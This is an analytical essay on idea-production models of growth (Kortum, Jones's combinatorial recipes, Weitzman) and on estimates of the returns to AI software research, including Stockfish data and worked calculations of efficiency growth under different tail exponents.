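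The dispute affects what to expect from a large increase in research. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank where Goldschlag works, observes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding researchers, including AI systems, is the way to raise growth. If the obstacle is instead in turning ideas into output, more researchers would produce more ideas but raise living standards less. Even on Bloom and colleagues' estimate, a one-off doubling of research effort would leave technology only 25 percent above its previous path.

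## 2021 to 2025: exponential growth without a Pareto assumption

Almost every model so far that gets steady growth from random draws needs a Pareto tail, and the usual explanation for such tails relies on steady growth. In 2021 Jones described this as a "chicken and egg" problem. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, a working paper that year and a journal article in 2023, shows that steady growth does not need a Pareto tail if the number of draws rises fast enough, which could happen if new ideas are combinations of old ones.

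### Ideas as combinations

Paul Romer had stressed combinations since the early 1990s. In an article for the economics website Econlib, he points out that the periodic table contains about a hundred elements, which gives about 94 million ways to pick four of them. (This counts each order separately. Ignoring the order leaves 3.9 million.) There are far more combinations when each can have any number of ingredients. Each ingredient is either in or out, so N ingredients make 2^N combinations, about a thousand for 10 and a million for 20. Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that 266 ingredients make about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

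Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modeled growth as a process in which researchers combine existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Each successful combination is a new idea that can be combined again. Clancy illustrates the process with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of pairs work, researchers gain 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more. Progress looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and then explodes. The number of untried pairs reaches about 1.6 million after five rounds and 153 million after six.

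But tests cost money. If each costs $1 million, the entire American GDP of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. Once there are more untried pairs than researchers can afford to test, additional pairs make no difference.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate this part of Weitzman's model in a compact form. Suppose there are H untried combinations and researchers spread a budget B evenly over them. Each combination succeeds with a probability that depends on the money spent on it, B/H. When H is very large, B/H is tiny, and the probability is roughly proportional to it:

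new ideas = H × (constant × B/H) = constant × B

The number of combinations cancels out. If the constant is one success per $10 million, a budget of $1 billion yields 100 new ideas a year, whether there are a billion untried combinations or a trillion. Research spending is a fixed share of output, and output rises with the stock of ideas, so both grow exponentially. Weitzman concludes that people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth.

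Jones found it puzzling that combinations mattered so little in a model designed around them. In Tsur and Zemel's version, an economy with a larger population grows permanently faster, a prediction that Jones had found to be wrong in 1995. Weitzman's model also treats each idea as either useful or useless, so a light bulb adds one more useful idea to a stock that already includes the candle. Jones kept the combinations but gave each one a productivity, drawn at random as in Kortum's model, so that a better light source replaces a worse one.

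### How the number of draws determines the best draw

Jones first needed a general rule for how the best draw rises with the number of draws. As before, let S(x) be the chance that a draw exceeds x, and let Z be the best of K draws. S(Z) is then the chance that the next draw beats the best so far. This chance shrinks as K grows, but Jones proved that K × S(Z) settles into the same distribution whatever the shape of S, as long as it is continuous. When K is large, the chance that K × S(Z) is at least m is

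e^(−m)

which describes an exponential random variable with a mean of one.

The proof is short. Let x be the level that a single draw exceeds with probability m/K. Since S falls as productivity rises, K × S(Z) is at least m only when Z is no higher than x. For that, all K draws must be at or below x. Each one is with probability 1 − m/K, and the draws are independent, so the probability for all of them is

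(1 − m/K)^K

This approaches e^(−m) as K grows. At K = 1,000 and m = 1 it is 0.3677, and the limit is 0.3679.

From the arithmetic of records, we already know that after K draws, the chance that the next draw is a record averages about 1/K. The theorem also shows how much this chance varies. After 1,000 draws it is ε/1,000, where ε is the exponential random variable. Nine times out of ten, ε lies between 0.05 and 3, so the chance lies between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330. The chance is low when an earlier draw happened to be unusually good.

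To find how Z grows, one puts a particular tail into the equation

K × S(Z) = ε

and solves for Z. With a Pareto tail, K × Z^(−α) = ε, so Z = (K/ε)^(1/α). If K grows at rate n, Z grows at n/α on average, which is Kortum's result.

With an exponential distribution whose mean is 1, K × e^(−Z) = ε, so

Z = ln K − ln ε

The best draw, Z, rises with the logarithm of the number of draws, K. For Z to grow exponentially, the logarithm of K must also grow exponentially, so K itself must grow much faster than exponentially.

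### Thin tails and 2^N recipes

Jones calls each combination a recipe. If researchers have evaluated every recipe that N ingredients can make, then K = 2^N and ln K = 0.69 × N. The best draw is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients. If N grows by 2 percent a year, so does technology, even though the tail is thin.

With 100 ingredients there are about 10^30 recipes, and the best has a productivity of about 69. With 200 there are about 10^60, and the best has a productivity of about 139. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes. If the number of recipes only doubled, the best productivity would rise from 69.3 to 70.0.

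The number of ingredients itself must grow exponentially. Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar also used 2^N combinations in a 2020 paper that inspired Jones, but they added one new good per period. The number of combinations then grows only exponentially, so they needed a Pareto tail, as Kortum did.

In Jones's model, researchers add new ingredients and learn the productivity of every recipe those ingredients make possible. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, the number of ingredients, N, grows exponentially only if the number of researchers does, so growth is still semi-endogenous.

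The exponential distribution is one member of the Weibull family, for which

S(x) = e^(−x^w)

The exponent w measures how thin the tail is. It is 1 for the exponential distribution, and the tail of the normal distribution behaves much like a Weibull tail with w = 2. The best of K draws grows in proportion to (ln K)^(1/w), so with 2^N recipes technology is proportional to N^(1/w). If N rises each year in proportion to research effort, R, then

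growth rate of A = constant × R × A^(−w)

This is the idea production function again, with λ = 1 and β = w. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β = 3.1 for the American economy could therefore result equally well from an exponentially growing number of draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 3.1 or from combinatorial draws from a Weibull distribution with w = 3.1. Draws from a normal distribution would also fit if new ingredients became harder to evaluate, with each researcher evaluating about 30 percent fewer a year whenever N doubled.

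### Matching the tail to the number of draws

The thinner the tail of the distribution, the faster the number of draws, K, must increase to keep growth steady. The table applies Jones's theorem to seven distributions, first with K growing at a constant rate n and then with K = 2^N and N growing at a constant rate g.

| Distribution | Best of K draws grows with | Growth when K grows at rate n | Growth when K = 2^N |
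|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | fades | fades |
| Normal | √(ln K) | fades | g/2 |
| Weibull | (ln K)^(1/w) | fades | g/w |
| Exponential | ln K | fades | g |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln K) | fades | accelerates |
| Pareto | K^(1/α) | n/α | accelerates |
| Log-Pareto | e^(K^(1/α)) | accelerates | accelerates |

*The lognormal entry assumes that the logarithm of a draw has a standard deviation of 1.*

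The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has a tail so thin that even 2^N recipes produce only linear growth. With that many recipes, a Pareto tail is far too fat for steady exponential growth. At α = 3, every three additional ingredients multiply the number of recipes by eight, which doubles the best draw. If researchers start with 100 ingredients and the number grows by 2 percent a year, they add two in the first year and technology improves by 59 percent. Once there are 1,000 ingredients, they add 20 in a year and technology improves a hundredfold.

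Growth also explodes with a lognormal distribution, but more slowly. Technology grows by about 12 percent a year with 100 ingredients and about 24 percent with 400. For steady growth, the number of draws, K, must grow at a pace between the two cases in the table, with its logarithm rising in proportion to the square of time.

Jones also worked out exactly which tails produce steady growth from combinatorial draws. The percentage by which S(x) falls when x rises by 1 percent must increase in proportion to some power of x, at least far out in the tail. For a Pareto distribution, this percentage is α at every level. It is proportional to x for the exponential distribution and to x² for the normal. The gamma and logistic distributions also meet the condition.

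So Jones replaces one restriction on the tail with another. The new one seems easier to accept because so many familiar distributions satisfy it, but growth still depends on whether the distribution is normal or lognormal. If a recipe's productivity is the sum of many small effects from its ingredients, it tends to be normally distributed and growth is steady, but if those effects multiply, it tends to be lognormal and growth explodes. It isn't obvious which is more realistic, and patent values are too indirect a measure of productivity to show which is right.

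At the other extreme, a sufficiently fat tail needs no growth in research at all. A draw has a log-Pareto distribution if its logarithm is Pareto, so that

S(x) = 1/(ln x)^α

At α = 1, Jones's equation gives ln Z = K/ε. A constant number of researchers makes a constant number of draws each year, so K rises linearly. Apart from random shocks, the logarithm of Z does too, so Z grows exponentially. This reproduces Romer's 1990 model.

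Kortum had found no fixed distribution that could do this. He considered only distributions whose best draw, once shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution. But the best draw from a log-Pareto distribution does so only after one takes its logarithm.

Jones presents the log-Pareto case as an illustration of the method and doubts that it describes the world. At α = 1, one draw in ten exceeds 22,000, and one in a hundred exceeds a number with 44 digits. Productivity would then differ between firms far more than it does, and the random shocks to growth would be so large that they had no finite average.

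### Counting valuable ideas

The aggregate equations look the same in both models, but Kortum and Jones predict different numbers of valuable ideas. In both, a valuable idea is a record, and the yearly number of records per technology is the number of new draws divided by K. This number is constant in Kortum's model. In Jones's model, where K = 2^N, it is 0.69 times the number of ingredients added that year, so it grows at the same rate as N.

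The records are correspondingly smaller. With 100 ingredients growing by 2 percent a year and an exponential distribution, each technology has about 1.4 records a year, and each record raises productivity by about 1.4 percent. With 200 ingredients, it has 2.8 records a year, and each adds 0.7 percent. Growth is 2 percent a year in both cases. A Pareto distribution with α = 3 gives the same growth with one record about every 17 years, each an improvement of 40 percent on average.

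Kortum had stressed that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones extended the series and added other measures:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US patents granted to American inventors | 1915–1985 | about 40,000 a year throughout |
| US patents granted to American inventors | 1985–2019 | from 40,000 to 186,000 |
| Breakthrough patents | 1900–1980 | fourfold increase |
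| Breakthrough patents | 1980–2002 | roughly eightfold increase |
| Academic publications | 1970–2020 | five- to ninefold increase |

In 2019 the US Patent Office granted 390,000 patents, 52 percent of them to foreign inventors. Jones considers the total more relevant than the domestic count, because a country can use ideas from anywhere. If each patent were as large an improvement as in Kortum's model, the rise in the total would have made the economy grow eight times as fast.

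Patent counts may overstate growth in new ideas because patent law changed. Reforms in the 1980s strengthened patents and encouraged firms to seek more of them, so a patent granted in 2020 may represent a smaller advance than one granted in 1980. The number of new ideas could have stayed constant while the number of patents grew.

Jones offers two pieces of evidence against this. One is Bryan Kelly and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents, which they identified by searching patent texts for those that differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Inventors would probably have patented ideas this important under the old rules too. Some of the increase since 1950 comes from computers and electronics, where the number of breakthroughs grew by 9.1 percent a year, but it also grew by 2.0 percent a year in all other fields.

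The second is the growth of patenting between 1950 and 1990, mostly before the surge. Patents rose in 121 of 129 technology classes, by 3.6 percent a year on average. The exceptions were mainly in industries that were declining or moving abroad, such as leather and railways. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because American inventors received about as many patents in 1985 as in 1950. Foreign inventors must account for most of the growth before 1985. Whether that growth contradicts Kortum depends on whether one counts the ideas Americans produce or the ideas they can use.

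Publications support the same conclusion as patents. They grew by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year, depending on the database. But a publication does not have to improve on earlier work, so the number of publications is a poor measure of records.

On balance these figures support Jones's conclusion that the flow of ideas is rising, but they don't fit his model closely. In the model, the number of records grows steadily, while the improvement each one makes shrinks just as steadily. In the data, the number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, while research employment grew rapidly. Breakthrough patents then rose about eightfold in 22 years without a comparable acceleration in economic growth. Jones acknowledges that long delays and measurement problems must be part of the explanation.

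The model can also fit many patterns. If each researcher evaluates a fixed number of ingredients a year, patents per researcher are constant. If knowledge of earlier ingredients helps researchers evaluate new ones, patents per researcher rise, and if new ingredients become harder to evaluate, patents per researcher fall. The model could therefore explain the increase in patents per dollar of research that Fort and colleagues found, without assuming that patents became easier to get. It could also explain the halving of patents per researcher that Kortum observed between 1957 and 1989. But it rules out a flow of ideas that stays constant indefinitely while technology grows exponentially.

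### Evaluating the recipes

The model's least believable assumption is that researchers evaluate every recipe. Going from 100 to 101 ingredients adds about 10^30 recipes, and the next ingredient adds twice as many.

Clancy points out that growth would slow if each evaluation used real resources. Research budgets can grow exponentially, but the required number of evaluations grows much faster. Jones's model therefore requires researchers to sort through almost all recipes without using resources and spend their time only on the promising ones.

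Jones argues that this may be possible. Researchers can reject a bad recipe, such as chicken ice cream, without making it, and chess grandmasters often find the best move among an enormous number of continuations. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1910 that useless combinations never even occurred to an inventor. In Jones's model, if each researcher handles a fixed number of ingredients a year, the number of records per researcher also stays constant, so researchers have enough time to develop each one. Research teams have grown and patents now combine more technologies, which suggests to Jones that finding the best recipes takes more people than it used to.

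This defence conflicts with the model's assumption that draws are independent. If each recipe's productivity is independent of the others, researchers learn nothing about untried recipes from the ones they have tried, so they cannot tell which to discard. A chess player can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar outcomes. Researchers can take shortcuts only to the extent that the productivities of similar recipes are correlated.

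Jones leaves correlation between recipes to future work but expects the main result to survive if the correlation is weak enough, because large blocks of similar recipes would then behave like single independent draws. Thin tails make the growth rate less sensitive to correlation. Suppose correlation reduces the effective number of draws from K to its square root. With an exponential distribution, this halves the logarithm of the number of draws, and so the level of technology, but the growth rate stays the same. In Kortum's model, the same change would halve the growth rate.

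Strong correlation would change the model more fundamentally. Suppose each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of productivity, whatever else is in the recipe. Researchers could then test the ingredients one by one and include all the helpful ones. They would find the best of 2^N recipes with N tests, and its productivity would grow in proportion to N. Growth would be as fast as with draws from an exponential distribution, but it would come from accumulating useful ingredients, and the shape of the tail would not matter. Real technologies probably lie between this case and complete independence.

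Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl are less optimistic about search. In their model, which Clancy also discusses, researchers become less able to search through combinations as the number of combinations grows. Growth therefore slows but never stops, and they expect that even very capable AI could only postpone the slowdown.

### Shrinking profits

Firms would also lose their reason to do research. In Kortum's model, markups depend on the percentage by which the best idea beats the second best, and that percentage stays the same on average. With an exponential distribution whose mean is 1, the best draw beats the second best by one unit on average, however high both are. That gap is about 1.4 percent of the best draw with 100 ingredients and 0.14 percent with 1,000. New records also arrive more often, so each owner keeps the lead for less time.

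If firms relied on these markups to pay for research, they would do less and less of it, and growth would decline. Jones avoids the problem by assuming that a fixed share of people do research. He also shows that a planner maximising everyone's welfare would keep a constant share of people in research, so the technology itself could support steady growth. He does not explain why private firms would pay for the research.

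Percentage differences in productivity shrink in the same way. After K draws, the best draw for each good is ln K − ln ε, and only ε differs between goods. The standard deviation across goods stays at about 1.3 units while the average keeps rising, so the ratio between them falls from about 2 percent with 100 ingredients to 0.2 percent with 1,000. In Kortum's model the percentage differences stay constant. Jones sees this as a reason to look for another theory of why firms differ, since the distribution of ideas would no longer explain it. But that would give up a considerable advantage of Kortum's model, which explains growth, markups and differences in productivity with a single assumption.

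### Evidence from drug molecules

Several studies of patents support the premise that inventors mostly combine what already exists. Jones cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades.

Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, examined this more directly by breaking drugs down into their chemical ingredients. Most conventional drugs consist of a carbon backbone with several functional groups attached, which are small clusters of atoms that largely determine how the molecule behaves in the body. Teng used an algorithm to find 1,044 different functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergic drugs and drug candidates from 310 firms.

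Teng counts a drug as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. A recombination contains only known groups, but in a set that the firm had not used before. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs were recombinations and 13 percent were novel. The rest reused one of the firm's existing sets. The share of recombinations falls to 65 percent if the set must be new to the whole market. Over the two decades, the novel share fell from 20 to 8 percent, while the share of recombinations rose from 68 to 82 percent.

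Part of this shift is almost automatic, because a group can be new only once and the list of known groups keeps growing. But even as new groups became rarer, firms patented about 650 new drugs a year throughout the period.

That steady number fits poorly with Jones's model. In the model, the yearly number of records depends on how many ingredients researchers add, because they evaluate every recipe as soon as its last ingredient is available. Firms introduced fewer and fewer new functional groups, so the number of records should have fallen. Instead, firms kept finding new drugs among combinations of old groups. This is not a direct test, because a patented drug need not be a record and Teng has no figures for how much firms spent on anti-allergic research. Still, the pattern looks more like Weitzman's model, in which researchers face far more combinations than they can try. The 1,044 groups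 form about 10 trillion sets of five, and firms had patented fewer than 14,000 drugs.

Novel ingredients remain valuable. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, the stock market valued patents on novel drugs nearly three times as highly as patents on drugs that reused an old set of groups. Patents on drugs that recombined old groups were worth 73 to 95 percent more than patents on drugs that reused a set, depending on whether all the groups came from the firm's own earlier drugs.

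Teng also built a model in which firms can either look for new ingredients or recombine known ones. If recombination became impossible, the rate at which new products replace old ones would immediately fall by about 80 percent, and eventually to zero. The eventual fall to zero follows largely from an assumption that discoveries increasingly duplicate known ingredients. The model makes recombination cheaper for firms that know more ingredients, but it does not include 2^N recipes either.

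The number of possible recipes may also be far smaller than the 2^N in Jones's model. Half of those 2^N recipes contain at least N/2 ingredients, but the average drug in Teng's data has only about five functional groups, and chemists avoid adding many more because potency, absorption and safety would suffer. If a recipe can have only five ingredients, there are roughly N^5/120 recipes. Doubling N then multiplies the number of recipes by 32, whereas in Jones's model it squares the number. An exponentially growing number of ingredients would produce only an exponentially growing number of draws, and steady growth would again require a Pareto tail.

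Many technologies avoid this limit because a finished invention can serve as a single ingredient in the next one. A phone maker combines a screen, a battery and a processor, and the processor alone contains thousands of earlier ideas. The total number of ideas in a product can therefore keep rising even if each inventor combines only a few parts. But then inventors search only among combinations of the parts they already have, and they may never find a good recipe whose intermediate steps are useless.

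## 2024 to 2026: measuring the returns to AI software research

Kortum's model of Pareto draws and Jones's model of combinations both lead to the idea production function, so economists can apply it to a new field without first settling how researchers there find ideas. Since 2024 several groups have applied it to AI software, mainly to estimate r, the returns to research. In the simplest models, AI systems that did their own research could keep speeding up progress only if r were above 1.

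### From growth rates to r

For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency. Research effort, R, includes the computers on which researchers run experiments as well as the researchers themselves. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation to show how A depends on past research. Over any period,

increase in A^β = constant × total of R^λ over the period

At λ = 1, the total on the right is the number of new draws, so A^β rises linearly with K, the stock of draws. When both A and R grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of A divided by that of R.

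This shortcut can fail badly in a young field. Suppose researchers made 100 draws in the past, make 100 this year and will make 120 next year. Research effort is growing by 20 percent a year, but the stock of draws doubles this year. Efficiency depends on the stock, so dividing efficiency growth by 20 percent makes research look far more productive than it is.

### Chess, vision and other software

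The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change on a shared platform, and each test is about as close to a random draw of an idea as real data get. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They converted gains in playing strength into savings of computing time, counting 100 points on the Elo rating scale as about a doubling of efficiency.

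Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. The ratio of these growth rates suggests an r of 2.4, but a full statistical fit to 255 observations gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The ratio overstates r because the stock of past work was small at the start. After allowing for duplication using the fitted exponents, cumulative research rose roughly tenfold over the period, while the yearly amount less than tripled.

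The Stockfish data also support the basic assumption that more research produces faster progress, since a version of the equation in which testing has no effect fits significantly worse. But developers may test more when they see promising leads, which would distort the estimate. Erdil and colleagues found no such support in the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used. Research effort and productivity both rise so smoothly in those data that 67 years of them are about as informative about the separate values of λ and β as three independent years would be. The ratio r is easier to estimate, and Erdil and colleagues put it at 0.25 for the American economy, slightly below Bloom and colleagues' 0.32.

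For four other kinds of software, they had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Their prior for r was very broad, with equal chances of r being above or below 1 and a 90 percent chance of it lying between 0.03 and 37. They then updated this prior using each field's single growth rate.

| Software | Period | Efficiency growth per year | r, central estimate | r, 90% range |
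|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 55% | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 152% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 113% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 41% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 12% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

*The Stockfish range follows from its standard error.*

SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources. The r for SAT solvers is high partly because the number of authors in the field grew by only about 9 percent a year. The efficiency figure is also rough, because it combines a finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

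The central estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are almost the same as the result of dividing one growth rate by the other, so they share the weakness seen in the Stockfish case. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and colleagues worked, puts more weight on Stockfish because the Stockfish data are the best.

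### Estimates for modern AI

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from these results in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. Typical efficiency grew by 28 percent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent, which gives an r of around 4.

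Eth and Davidson then raised the estimates of r. They thought that counting improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, might double r, because these gains multiply with those from better training methods. Counting entirely new capabilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might double it again. Their best guess was an r of about 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers could not keep increasing the number of experiments.

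These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. Counting more kinds of progress raises r only if the effort behind them did not grow correspondingly faster than the effort already counted. Even an r of 4 would have a precedent, since Forethought cites an estimate of about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. That estimate agrees with the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chip density.

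Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two further estimates in 2025. The first used published papers as the measure of research and gave a central r above 1 for language models, higher than for vision or reinforcement learning but again very uncertain. The second used data on OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With two thirds of the weight on computing, research inputs grew slightly faster than the efficiency of language models, so r is just under 1.

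OpenAI also benefits from research it does not pay for. For instance, language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill expect academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including academic research would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

### Reading r as a tail exponent

If research consists of independent draws from a fixed Pareto distribution, and λ = 1, then β = α and

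r = 1/α

An estimate of r then implies a tail exponent. None of the AI papers derives such an exponent or assumes that ideas are Pareto draws. The exponents below are an interpretation of the papers' estimates, which would fit other explanations of diminishing returns equally well.

On this reading, the Stockfish estimate implies an α of about 1.2. The central estimates for the other four fields imply values between 0.3 and 0.9. Forethought's best guess implies an α of 0.25 to 1, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware. The implied α for the American economy is 3 to 4.

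The assumption that λ = 1 strongly affects the estimate of α. In the Stockfish fit, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48. If the low λ means that many tests duplicate each other, α equals β, so it is 0.48 instead of 1.2. For the other fields, the 90 percent range for λ runs from below 0.4 to above 5, so the data provide almost no information about duplication.

If efficiency is a single technology, an α near 1 also implies implausibly large jumps, because half of all records would at least double efficiency. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested single changes to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and most gave less than a twofold gain. As with chips, the low overall exponent could come from several technologies whose improvements multiply, such as three with an α of 3 each.

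α depends on the unit of productivity too. If a draw exceeds x with probability x^(−α), its square exceeds x whenever the draw itself exceeds √x, which has probability x^(−α/2). Squaring the measure therefore halves α, although the ideas are exactly the same.

This matters for AI because researchers use very different measures of progress. One is how far a model's errors in predicting text exceed the unavoidable minimum. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, this excess error fell by about 6 percent for each doubling of training compute. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Cunningham and colleagues use e^ECI as their measure of capability, and it rises by about 6.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, an α of 1 for efficiency becomes the following in the other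 units:

| Measure of progress | Effect of doubling efficiency | α |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2-fold increase | 1 |
| Inverse of the excess error | 7% increase | 11 |
| e^ECI | 90-fold increase | 0.15 |

On the ECI itself, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the same draws follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that grows exponentially when research effort does, but several measures can meet that condition. A lower α for software than for corn is therefore partly a result of measuring software in computing power and corn in bushels.

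### A worked example

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues collected the growth rates needed to estimate r for leading AI companies. In the table, "pretraining" means the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of pretraining, main estimate | 3-fold |
| Efficiency of pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold |
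| Efficiency of pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold |
| Efficiency of all stages, two estimates | 3.5-fold and 10-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power for AI systems that assist research | no data |

Cunningham and colleagues combine staff and computing power into one measure of research effort by weighting each input's growth rate by its share of spending. The reasoning is that a company shifts money towards whichever input helps more, until an extra dollar helps equally on either. If it then spends twice as much on computing as on staff, 1 percent more computing power contributes twice as much as 1 percent more staff.

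Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the remainder goes on computing. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of models it released. With staff growing 2.5-fold a year and experimental computing growing as fast as the supply of chips, the growth of research inputs in logarithms is

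(1/3) × ln 2.5 + (2/3) × ln 3.3 = 0.31 + 0.80 ≈ 1.10

which means that inputs triple every year. Dividing by the growth of efficiency gives α:

| Efficiency growth per year | In logarithms | r | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.1 | 0.48 |

Cunningham and colleagues round all the growth rates to threefold and set r at 1. The relative weights on staff and computing hardly matter, because the two have grown at similar rates. With threefold efficiency growth, α is 0.83 if all the weight is on staff and 1.09 if it is all on computing.

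Two other problems are harder to fix. The threefold estimate of efficiency growth covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures mostly start in 2022. If research inputs grew more slowly before then, r was higher than 1. AI systems have also begun to do part of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this work would raise the estimate of recent input growth, perhaps by a lot, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it.

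### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

The choice between an α of 0.5 and one of 2.7 depends almost entirely on how fast efficiency has grown. Researchers infer efficiency from improvements that larger models and more data do not explain, because nobody observes it directly.

The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted an equation to the test results of several hundred published models. The equation treats better algorithms as an increase in the "effective" amount of computing and data, so a year of progress has the same effect as training on a budget several times larger. Their central estimate was that efficiency doubled every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. With inputs tripling every year, that range alone allows an α between 0.7 and 1.9.

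The higher estimates in the table of growth rates also cover methods applied after pretraining. The lower ones come from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained small models with older and newer methods instead of comparing published results. They estimated that all the advances from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency less than 100-fold for small models, or about 1.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold improvement over the same period.

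Much of the gap comes from scale, because some methods save more computing as models grow. An older design needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amount of training computing that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. This estimate is still well below 22,000-fold, and it relies on experiments with models far smaller than those of 2023.

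Gains that depend on scale fit poorly with the sampling model, in which an idea's productivity never changes once researchers have found it. The Transformer's advantage over the older design kept growing as companies bought more computing power, without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same algorithms. Their measured efficiency grows by 63 percent a year if the baseline is the older design, but not at all if it is an ordinary Transformer. With inputs tripling every year, r would be 0.44 using the first baseline and zero using the second.

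Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies needed them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. We can't tell from the historical record how many such methods exist.

Better training data account for another part of measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the creators of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. Companies also pay people to write and check data, but there are hardly any public figures on this spending. If it has grown faster than spending on staff and computing, estimates of r that leave it out are too high.

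In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill explains that selection bias can push the estimates in either direction. The usual method divides the yearly improvement at a given scale by the improvement that comes from greater scale. Suppose the logarithm of performance rises by 0.1 a year, and 1 percent more scale appears to raise performance by 0.1 percent. A year of better algorithms is then worth a 2.7-fold increase in scale. If the true effect of scale is twice as large, a year is worth only a 1.6-fold increase.

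Estimates based on published models can get the effect of scale wrong because developers choose how large to make their models. If developers with the best algorithms train smaller models, scale looks less useful than it is, and the method overstates algorithmic progress. If they also have the most data and computing power, the method understates it. Whitfill compared the published results with experiments that hold algorithms fixed, and made a first rough estimate that progress was overstated about ninefold.

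That correction is probably too large. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce threefold annual growth to 13 percent, or less than a fourfold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain even in very small models, from only some of the period's advances. But a smaller overstatement is plausible, and together with the findings on scale, it makes an α above 1 more likely for pretraining. Including later stages of training makes an α above 1 less likely, so the evidence does not rule out any of the three values in the worked example.

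### What happens if research inputs stop growing

If inputs keep tripling every year, the sampling model predicts that efficiency will keep growing at its present rate, whatever α is. But inputs cannot grow this fast for long. A company that started with 5,000 employees and grew its staff 2.5-fold a year would need more people than there are on Earth after about 16 years.

Suppose instead that research inputs stay at today's level. Because they have been tripling every year, all past research amounts to only about 11 months of work at the current pace. The stock of draws therefore doubles in the first 11 months, but the next doubling takes 22 months and the one after that 44. Relative to today, efficiency after t years is

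(1 + 1.10 × t)^(1/α)

which in the long run rises in proportion to time^(1/α).

| Gain in efficiency | α = 2.7 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year of constant inputs | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 4.7-fold |
| After 5 years of constant inputs | 2.0-fold | 6.5-fold | 50-fold |
| After 10 years of constant inputs | 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 180-fold |
| After 10 years if inputs keep tripling | 58-fold | 59,000-fold | 10 billion-fold |

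At α = 0.48, the absolute gain gets larger every year, but it still shrinks as a percentage. In the eleventh year, efficiency grows by about 3 percent at α = 2.7, 9 percent at α = 1 and 20 percent at α = 0.48.

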